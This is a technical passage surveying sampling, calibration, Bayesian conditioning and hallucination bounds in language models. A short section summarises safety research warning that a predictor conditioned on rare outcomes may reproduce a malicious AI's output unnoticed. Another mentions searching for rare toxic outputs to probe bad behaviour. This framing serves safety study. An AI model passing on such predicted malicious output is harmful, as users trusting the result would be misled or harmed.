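Practical methods therefore keep some randomness but suppress unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence of pure sampling to an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens, which are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. If bad tokens make up 1% of the probability at every step, 87% of 200-token texts will contain at least one. When they sampled from GPT-2 without restrictions, the model assigned the resulting text a lower probability than human text.

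Lowering the temperature makes the tail less likely but also changes the relative probabilities of good tokens. Top-k sampling removes the tail, but no single k suits every context. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", almost all the probability belongs to one or two tokens, so a k of 40 includes dozens of poor ones, whose probability then rises when the sampler renormalizes. After "She picked up the", hundreds of nouns would fit, and the same k excludes most of them. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, say 95%, which means few tokens in the first case and many in the second. With a suitable threshold, it brought the perplexity of GPT-2's text close to that of human text.

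*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such methods work. The paper proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. This guarantee still allows very unlikely tokens, such as one with a true probability of one in a billion.

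The drawback of nucleus sampling is reduced coverage of human text. Suppose a calibrated model's nucleus holds exactly 95% of the probability at every step. Human writers will then choose a token outside it 5% of the time, so only about 0.6% of 100-token human passages will stay inside it throughout. The sampler could never produce the others. Its log loss on human text is infinite, because it gives zero probability to some of the tokens people use.

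Cao and colleagues measured the same trade-off for temperature, using log loss on human text as an inverse measure of diversity. They tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, and each reduction lowered entropy and raised log loss, as expected if training had already found the best temperature for predicting human text. The temperature at which entropy equaled log loss was similar for small and large models.

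Instruction tuning, post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, also reduced entropy and raised log loss. The effect was greater in larger models, and the largest ended up with too little entropy. This may explain how assistants can write long, coherent answers when their base models drift, though with less variety. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning seemed to widen the gap between entropy and log loss. Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer configuration. They also caution that the effect did not increase with size in every model family.

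### Calibration without a higher log loss

In principle, a model can have the right entropy without losing coverage. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* proved that applying the best temperature to whole texts makes entropy equal log loss without raising the log loss. This differs from lowering the temperature at each token.

Suppose a text starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, but only one is possible after B. Each A text therefore has a probability of 6%, and the B text has 40%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 at each token raises A's share from 60% to 69%. Applying it to whole texts squares each text's probability and renormalizes, which lowers A's share to 18%. Whole-text temperature penalizes a token that leads to many uncertain continuations, which suits a model that tends to go off track. But computing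 it exactly requires a sum over every possible text.

Cao and colleagues replace that sum with a prediction of future entropy:

$$p'(y_t\mid y_{<t})\ \propto\ p(y_t\mid y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\,e^{-\alpha_t H(y_t)}$$

Here $H(y_t)$ is the expected entropy of the rest of the text after $y_t$. With $\alpha_t=1$, A gets a weight of $0.6^2\times\tfrac1{10}=0.036$ and B gets $0.4^2=0.16$, which again gives A 18%. The results match exactly here because A's continuations are equally likely, but in general the formula is an approximation.

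The procedure starts at the last token and works backwards. At each position it chooses the $\alpha_t$ that minimizes log loss, then trains predictors of future entropy for use one position earlier. The theorem assumes these predictors can reach a small error on new data. The adjusted model's entropy then stays close to its log loss, which is no higher than the original model's.

The procedure is hard to use because it needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token. For 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 100 million predictors, each trained on data from repeatedly sampling continuations. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical but offer it as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable.

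Versions that need less computation look only a few tokens ahead. The 2019 work corrected only for the entropy of the next token, which lowered the perplexity of one small model's long texts by almost 20 points. Ahmed and Singh's method, EPIC, looks several tokens ahead and reduces computation by estimating future entropy only for the few candidates that could still be sampled. In their tests, it beat top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling on grade-school mathematics and, with language models as judges, on creative writing and summarization. Min-p sampling discards tokens whose probability is low relative to that of the most likely token.

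Ahmed and Singh also prove that their adjustment calibrates the lookahead entropy without raising log loss. But the proof averages over prefixes taken from real text, so it does not cover a model that has already generated several hundred tokens, when the drift is largest.

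## What can be inferred from a calibrated conditional distribution?

Generating a long text is a hard test of a model's probabilities because small errors add up over many tokens. Other uses need only a short answer with its probability, or a set of samples to compare. Some of these uses still work when the probabilities are rough, but others require the model to be accurate about events it almost never generates.

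### When to answer and when to stay silent

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and silence scores 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of $p-c(1-p)$. This is positive when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% at $c=1$, 75% at $c=3$ and 90% at $c=9$.

Suppose $c=3$ and a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer, but only 60% are correct. At 95% confidence, the expected score is $0.95-3(0.05)=0.80$ per question, so answering looks worthwhile. The actual average is $0.60-3(0.40)=-0.60$. If the model had reported 60% confidence, it would have abstained under the rule and scored 0.

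*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a score for a model's confidence. It sets the penalty for an error to $t/(1-t)$, which makes the threshold $t$, and averages the result over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. A correct answer given with confidence $s$ then scores $s$, and a wrong one scores $s+\ln(1-s)$. The expected score is highest when $s$ equals the true chance of being right. The model in the example averages about −0.25 with a stated confidence of 95% and 0.23 with a stated confidence of 60%.

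In one test, twelve models wrote a confidence next to each answer. On SimpleQA, every model scored below zero, so all of them would have done better by never answering. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06, where a single wrong answer at 99.9% confidence scores −5.9. Because these confidences were written, the results don't show how well the same rule would work with a base model's token probabilities. This kind of overconfidence can be partly corrected. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on separate questions, a version of the relabelling $\kappa$, and found that it could make the confidences noticeably more reliable.

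### Votes, entropy and the least costly answer

With several samples, the simplest approach is to take the most common final answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. It requires only that the right answer be the most probable one, whatever its probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time. A vote over 25 samples is then right about 85% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 15%.

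A vote ignores how the losing samples are distributed. Semantic entropy takes this into account, by computing entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning:

$$H=-\sum_k \pi(k)\ln\pi(k)$$

Here $\pi(k)$ is the share of samples in group $k$. In the earlier example, 35 samples were Canberra, 13 were Sydney and 2 were Melbourne, which gives an entropy of 0.73 nats. If the other 15 samples had been 15 different cities, the entropy would be 1.42 nats, although Canberra would still have 70% of the samples. A user can send high-entropy questions to a person or a search engine. But the entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and post-training can make this more common. Wu and colleagues also note that proxies for uncertainty, including entropy over samples, often conflict with each other.

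When some mistakes cost more than others, the most probable answer may not be the best choice. If $\ell(a,k)$ is the cost of acting on $a$ when $k$ is true, the least costly action is

$$\hat a=\arg\min_a\sum_k \pi(k)\,\ell(a,k)$$

Suppose a model judges a patient's case to be routine with a probability of 60%, urgent with 30% and an emergency with 10%. The costs are as follows:

| Treat the case as | Cost if routine | Cost if urgent | Cost if emergency | Expected cost |
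|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 | 3 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Urgent | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Emergency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

"Urgent" is the best choice, although "routine" is twice as probable. If the true chances were 50%, 30% and 20%, the best choice would be to treat the case as an emergency, with an expected loss of 1.3 against 1.5. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best choice is the most probable answer, which a vote estimates.

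### Conditioning on the end of a text

A prompt fixes how a text begins, but users sometimes want to fix something else, such as how a story ends or what rating a review will receive. Writing "a one-star review" at the top is not equivalent to fixing the rating, because it conditions on the text carrying that label, and labelled texts may differ from the unlabelled texts that would receive one star.

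Bayes' rule gives the distribution the user wants. The model supplies the prior $p(y)$ over texts, and a function $\phi(y)$ gives the probability of the desired property for each finished text:

$$\sigma(y)=\frac{p(y)\,\phi(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}p(y)\,\phi(y)$$

Suppose a model continues "I bought this" with three kinds of review, and a classifier estimates the chance that each kind earns one star:

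| Kind of review | Prior | Chance of one star | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 70% | 1% | 0.007 | 10% |
| Mixed | 25% | 10% | 0.025 | 35% |
| Angry | 5% | 80% | 0.040 | 56% |

The products sum to $Z=0.072$, and dividing each one by $Z$ gives the posterior. For real text, nobody can list every possible review, so the calculation has to use samples. Rejection sampling draws a review and keeps it with probability $\phi(y)$. The kept reviews follow the posterior exactly, but the method keeps only 7.2% of the reviews it draws, or about one in 14.

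Importance sampling keeps every draw and gives it the weight $\phi(y)$. If the draws come from another distribution $q$, the weight becomes $p(y)\phi(y)/q(y)$. Of 100 reviews drawn from the model, about five are angry, and those five carry 56% of the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 100 weighted draws are equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

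More sampling cannot correct an error in the prior. Suppose angry reviews make up 5% of the total and enthusiastic ones 70%, but the model generates them 1% and 74% of the time. The posterior share of angry reviews then falls from 56% to 20%. This error adds only about 0.04 nats per review to the model's expected loss, or 0.0002 nats per token if a review has 200 tokens. Training does little to correct an error that small, and a calibration plot would hardly show it, since no probability is off by more than four percentage points. The posterior changes so much because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, and the model's probability for angry reviews is too low by a factor of five.

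### Keeping the promising half-finished texts

Rejection sampling becomes impractical for rare properties. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) tried to draw toxic stories from a tiny model trained on children's stories, as a test case for finding rare bad behaviour. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic.

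Sequential Monte Carlo spends the computation differently. It extends many partial texts in parallel, a token at a time, and now and then copies the promising ones and drops the others. For this it needs a measure of promise. Zhao and colleagues train a network, the twist function $\psi_t$, to estimate the average value of $\phi$ over all the ways the model might finish the text. If one half-written review has a 40% chance of earning one star and another has a 2% chance, resampling makes about 20 copies of the first for each copy of the second. When the tokens come from a distribution $q$, the weight at each step is

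$$w_t=\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(y_{\le t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{<t})}$$

A twist function makes the same kind of prediction that came up in semantic calibration. There, a network had to estimate the chance that its reply would end in a given answer in order to tilt its probabilities towards that answer. For that kind of tilt, the ideal twist function is exactly the bracketed factor in Nakkiran and colleagues' formula.

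In the toxic-story test, importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying story. Resampling with trained twists eventually gave nearly exact samples, and also using the twists to choose the tokens achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer parallel texts. Zhao and colleagues could verify this because their method bounds $\ln Z$ from above and below, and the gap between the bounds limits how far the samples are from the target. Since the model and the classifier define that target, the check cannot establish whether the model's own probability for such stories is right.

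*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents (models that act over many steps) that are available only through a company's API. The method samples actions from the agent itself, so the agent's probabilities cancel out of the weights and don't need to be known. The target distribution favours trajectories with high rewards and is the same as in reward training with a KL penalty. A small open model, trained on past attempts, estimates the future reward of each trajectory, and its estimates determine which trajectories are copied.

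Hwang and colleagues compared this method, using 15 trajectories per task, with running 15 independent attempts and keeping the best. On simulated science experiments, the method raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.533 to 0.597. On a crafting game, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.728 to 0.852 but lowered GPT-5.1's from 0.889 to 0.790. They suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident attempts gave the value model too little variety to learn from, so it discarded good trajectories. The scores measure the best reward found, not how closely the samples match the posterior. They are evidence that resampling helps search, which it could do even if the agent were not a calibrated prior.

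### Sampling from a sharpened base model

The function $\phi$ can come from the model itself. If $\phi(y)=p(y)^{\alpha-1}$, the target is the power distribution, proportional to $p(y)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ above 1, it favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability. This is equivalent to applying the whole-text temperature from the discussion of entropy, with $T=1/\alpha$. In the example from that discussion, a text starts with A 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely continuations. Otherwise it starts with B, which has only one continuation. At $\alpha=4$, A's share falls to 0.5%, whereas applying $T=1/4$ at each token would raise it to 84%.

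Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether this sharpening could replace reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only ratios of its probabilities are known:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and resample everything after it, which turns the text $y$ into a candidate $y'$.
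3. Accept the candidate with the probability below, where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

They compared it, at $\alpha=4$, with models trained by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm. The training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. MATH500 is a held-out part of MATH, and HumanEval consists of programming tasks.

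| Model | Test | Standard sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
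| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The sampler needed no training, answer key or reward, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The sampler beat GRPO by the most on HumanEval with Phi, but Phi was already post-trained, and the GRPO run had made it worse at programming.

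Later samplers for this method need less compute. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo and runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original. It scores as well or better in 13 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) samples continuations to look ahead and raised Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2% to 75.6%.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss disputed the explanation for these gains in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026). When they ran the sequential method with 64 parallel texts, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final texts shared only six distinct beginnings. Such a sample is too narrow to represent the power distribution. A cruder procedure, which periodically copies the most likely partial texts and drops the rest, recovered most of the benefit. They then trained a model to match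 the power distribution directly. It came much closer to the target than the samplers had, but its accuracy gains were inconsistent across models and tasks. The samplers therefore seem to work by searching for likely texts. *Scalable Power Sampling* had found that picking the most likely of 32 finished answers was consistently worse than power sampling, but that test did not select among partial texts.

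Power sampling also helps less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that it raised scores on the same 500 MATH problems by 2.35 to 3.50 points across three base models, but remained about 10 or 11 points behind reinforcement learning. Their ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, so this gain is fairly consistent with the three to eight points that Karan and Du gained over low-temperature sampling. On AIME, which is much harder, power sampling brought no consistent gain. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The model assigns high probability to repetitive text, so a search for likely text will find it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) likewise found that training on task rewards was consistently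 better than sharpening for models with 4 billion parameters.

A short calculation shows when sharpening should help. Let $P$ be the probability of a correct response under the power distribution. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(1-P)\Big(\mathbb{E}[\ln p(y)\mid \text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[\ln p(y)\mid \text{wrong}]\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ increases, accuracy rises only while correct responses have a higher average log-likelihood than wrong ones, with both averages taken over the power distribution at the current $\alpha$. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this difference the self-reward gap and uses it to decide when further sharpening is worthwhile. Calibration does not determine whether the gap is positive or negative for any particular question.

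Sharpening can also make a vote pick the wrong answer. Suppose three lines of reasoning, with a probability of 20% each, lead to the right answer, and one with 40% leads to a wrong answer. Without sharpening, the right answer wins the vote by 60% to 40%. Sharpening with $\alpha=4$ raises the probability of each line of reasoning to the fourth power before the votes are added up, which gives the wrong answer 84% of the probability. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered voting accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. In the case they examined most closely, the total probability of correct reasoning rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more.

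### Examples in the prompt as evidence

A model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, although its weights do not change. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this by the coherence of ordinary documents. Sentences in a document share a hidden topic or format, $\theta$, so a model that predicts text well must infer $\theta$ from what it has read. Examples in a prompt provide the same kind of evidence:

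$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\int p(x_{t+1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,d\theta$$

Coin flips can test this because the exact answer is known. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next flip is heads after $h$ heads in $t$ flips should be $(1+h)/(2+t)$. For example, after seven heads in ten flips, the probability is 67%.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with a biased prior and tend to disregard the coin's stated bias, but then update on the flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires. On this account, most of the remaining error comes from the prior. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found problems with the updates too. They showed seven post-trained models up to 100 flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%,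 while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

A strong prior for fair coins could explain why some models' predictions moved too little, but not why others moved too far. If the prior is a beta distribution, the usual choice for a coin's bias, the prediction always lies between the prior's mean and the observed share of heads, so a model that starts at 50% and has seen 75% heads should not predict 95%. A different prior, one that favours heavily biased coins, could produce that prediction, so the overshoot alone doesn't show whether the prior or the updating is at fault. In a simulated film recommender, the larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the user's ratings.

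*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduces a test for the martingale property that needs no assumption about the prior. If the order of the flips carries no information, a model's forecast for flip 51 should equal its forecast for flip 150, averaged over the flips it generates in between, because the model's own samples contain no new evidence about the coin.

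The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. After seeing 50 flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they failed more often when they generated 100 more. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the flips were replaced with numbers from a bell curve. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B did best on flips, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse.

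They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the failures show only that the models do not treat the flips as interchangeable. Any model that samples one token at a time has a joint distribution over sequences, and its forecasts always obey the rules of probability for that distribution. A good predictor of web text might not treat the flips as interchangeable either, since a list of heads and tails on a web page may be made up by a person or come from an exercise with a pattern. Either way, this is a problem for someone who wants to use a model to fill in missing patients in a medical trial, because the estimate would depend on how many patients the model had already made up.

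### Choosing what a predictor is conditioned on

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) takes conditioning much further. It proposes treating a very capable language model as a predictor of the world, seen through the process that collects its training text, which the paper compares to a camera. To predict what the camera will show, the model has to infer hidden facts about the world, and a user can exploit those inferences. For example, the user could condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for a document describing the outcome a year later. A good enough predictor would have to work out what the researcher would have found.

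Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of such models. One reason is that prediction is a simple objective, so they expect training for it to be more likely to produce a model that really pursues the intended goal than training for other goals. They assume that the model predicts each output as well as it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

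The danger they stress most is that the model may predict the output of another AI system without the user realizing it. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose 1% of documents on a hard research topic come from advanced AI systems, half of those documents contain a major breakthrough, and only one in a thousand human documents does. If the user conditions on a breakthrough, the probability that the author is an AI rises from 1% to

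$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.001}\approx 83\%$$

If a model predicts the output of a malicious AI, an accurate prediction may be harmful even though the model has no harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues would try to avoid this by adding conditions that make a human author more likely.

Such conditions have limits because a user can condition only on observations, not on facts. A web address or a byline is evidence about the author, but someone can fake it. Similarly, if a model predicts that a security camera will show a diamond in its vault, the diamond could be there, or a thief could have put a convincing picture in front of the camera. The model may also explain a condition in an unintended way. If the condition is that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family. A model with the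 information that he grew up there may instead infer that there was an earthquake. Written reasoning doesn't avoid the problem, because the user has to trust whichever reasoner the model is predicting. It is also unclear whether a model trained only on past text will make sensible predictions about the future.

Ordinary calibration tests provide little reassurance about the most valuable conditions. These conditions describe documents that are rare or have never existed, so there is almost no training text to check the model's probabilities against.

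### Where calibration is not enough

Calibration ensures that using the threshold rule to decide whether to answer won't lose points on average, but the rule may not gain any. If each error loses 3 points, a model that assigns a calibrated 70% to every question never answers and scores 0. A more refined model with the same accuracy might assign 95% to half of the questions and 45% to the rest. It would answer only the first half and average 0.40 points per question across all the questions.

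Voting and power sampling can work without calibration. Voting requires the correct answer to be the most common one, and power sampling requires correct responses to be more likely than wrong ones. Semantic entropy can also flag doubtful answers without calibration, as long as it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss requires more, because the probabilities of all outcomes that would cause large losses must be roughly correct, even for outcomes much less likely than the top answer.

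Bayesian conditioning depends most on the tails. When the evidence strongly favours something to which the model assigns low probability, the posterior depends on the ratio between small probabilities. Lowering an event's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand barely changes the model's average log loss or ECE, but it lowers the posterior odds by a factor of ten.

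## Must a calibrated model sometimes state falsehoods?

Suppose a base model's training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and a user asks the model to continue a sentence that starts with her name and "was born on". The best available forecast gives each date a probability of about 1/365. If the model samples from this forecast, it will write the wrong date about 364 times out of 365. Better calibration would not help, because the forecast is already as good as the data allow.

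Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated model hallucinates.

### Facts with no pattern

The limit applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post saying that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that was not trained on the post cannot distinguish it from many false variants. But a model that has learned how numbers work can get the inequality 572 < 120523 right without having seen it.

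For arbitrary facts, the important quantity is how much the training data left out. The Good–Turing method, which originated with Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this from the data alone. It uses the share of past observations that occurred exactly once as an estimate of the share of new observations that will be unfamiliar.

Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The estimate is then that 20% of new mentions will concern birthdays the corpus lacks. To see why, pick one of the 1,000 mentions at random and set it aside. There is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that birthday, and a new mention is in much the same position. In symbols, if fact $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being the subject of any one mention, then after $n$ independent mentions

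$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share seen once}]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{share never seen}]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

The two differ by at most $1/n$. Both are shares of mentions, not of people. If 50 people appear once each and another 50 appear 19 times each, half of the people appear only once, but the estimate is 50 of 1,000 mentions, or 5%.

### Kalai and Vempala's bound

The bound uses its own definition of calibration. Group together all the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches how often its statements occur in real text. The argument then has three steps, here with a once-seen rate of 20%:

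1. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts in new text are absent from the training data.
2. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements that are absent from the training data.
3. The model cannot tell which of these statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of $n$ training documents,

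$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{once-seen rate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose a calibrated model trains on a million posts about lunches, and there are a million plausible false statements about lunch for every true one. The last two terms of the bound are 0.0003 and 0.007, so at least 19.3% of the model's statements about lunch are false.

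The proof assumes that every document contains at most one fact, that all the facts in the training data are true, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since the training data contain no errors, the model cannot have copied its falsehoods from them.

A much stronger bound is impossible in general. Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the once-seen rate. It memorizes the facts in its training data and spreads the remaining probability over everything else. Other calibrated models can hallucinate far more often, such as one that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible statements.

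This version of the bound is uninformative for birthdays because each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, which makes the third term alone 300/364, or about 0.82. The birthday example needs a later theorem.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

The later theorem comes from the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues that also contains the rescaling argument for calibration. It starts from the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and errors, $\mathcal E$. Then set a test in which half of the strings come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test by accepting a string as valid when its own probability for the string is above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The theorem states that

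$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
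- $\delta$ is the miscalibration at a single threshold, the difference between the model's total probability on the strings it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, which is more than twice the error's weight in the test. If the model rejects valid strings that make up, for example, 20% of the training distribution, those strings make up 10% of the test. Calibration requires the model to put about 20% of its probability on the strings it rejects. Each rejected string has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, and the rest of the 20% falls on errors.

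The model performs at chance on the test for birthdays it has never seen. If it accepts a fraction $a$ of the 365 possible dates for a person, it rejects the true date with probability $1-a$ and accepts a random false one with probability $a$. The average of these two error probabilities is one half for any $a$. If 20% of questions concern such people, the test error is at least about 10%, and doubling this bound gives about 20%.

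For questions with arbitrary answers, the exact result, which holds with 99% probability for $N$ training examples, is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{once-seen rate}-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $|\mathcal E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a hypothetical once-seen rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the bound is 18.0% for a hundred million examples and 7.7% for a million. A model can memorize the birthdays of the people seen once and make all its errors on people it has never seen.

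The problem remains in this version, even though the training text can include "I don't know". A calibrated model abstains on a question as often as the people who wrote the text did, and they abstained based on what they knew. If 90% of documents that raise a person's birthday go on to state it, the model will state a date 90% of the time, whether or not it has learned the right one.

The revised paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It keeps both inequalities, puts more weight on how developers test models, and adds an experiment on this. It also corrects the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, which the preprint gave as 2 instead of 3.

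### Varying the share of once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the once-seen rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

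If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. The bound allows 50% only if miscalibration is at least about 50 points at that end. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the once-seen rate, but they treat the bound as a qualitative guide because the size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets.

Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. This makes a model overconfident in the repeated facts and leaves less probability for unfamiliar statements. In the bigram models, repeating about 6% of the examples halved hallucination in some cases. They also fine-tuned small neural language models on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-small, with a once-seen rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the data ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on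 direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

The 40% figure may not carry over to current assistants. T5 processes its input with a separate network, while GPT-2, like most current language models, uses a single network that predicts the next token. In the two GPT-2 models tested, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors but doesn't guarantee it. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may state the repeated facts too often. Some of the gain may come from a narrower range of output rather than from learning more facts.

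### Discoveries are unseen too

A true statement that nobody has written down is also absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model has almost no chance of producing one, because every unseen statement is equally unlikely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace this assumption. They suppose that the data make some unseen statements, the frontier, more plausible than the rest, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It follows that

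$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\ \le\ \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations on the frontier}}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If frontier statements have between a 10% and a 50% chance of being true, a model makes between one and nine false proposals for each discovery. The total number of proposals depends on how much probability the model gives to unseen statements, so a higher once-seen rate should lead to more discoveries and more false proposals.

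The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with once-seen rates from 0 to 100%. In one task, the models proposed chemical formulas with given properties, and a proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a material added to a database after the training data ended. In the other, they proposed edits to DNA sequences. Discoveries rose with the once-seen rate in both tasks and for both models. Hallucinations also rose on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data. When the second stage of training made three or five passes over the data, gpt-oss-20b's calibration error grew with the once-seen rate, and discoveries no longer rose with it.

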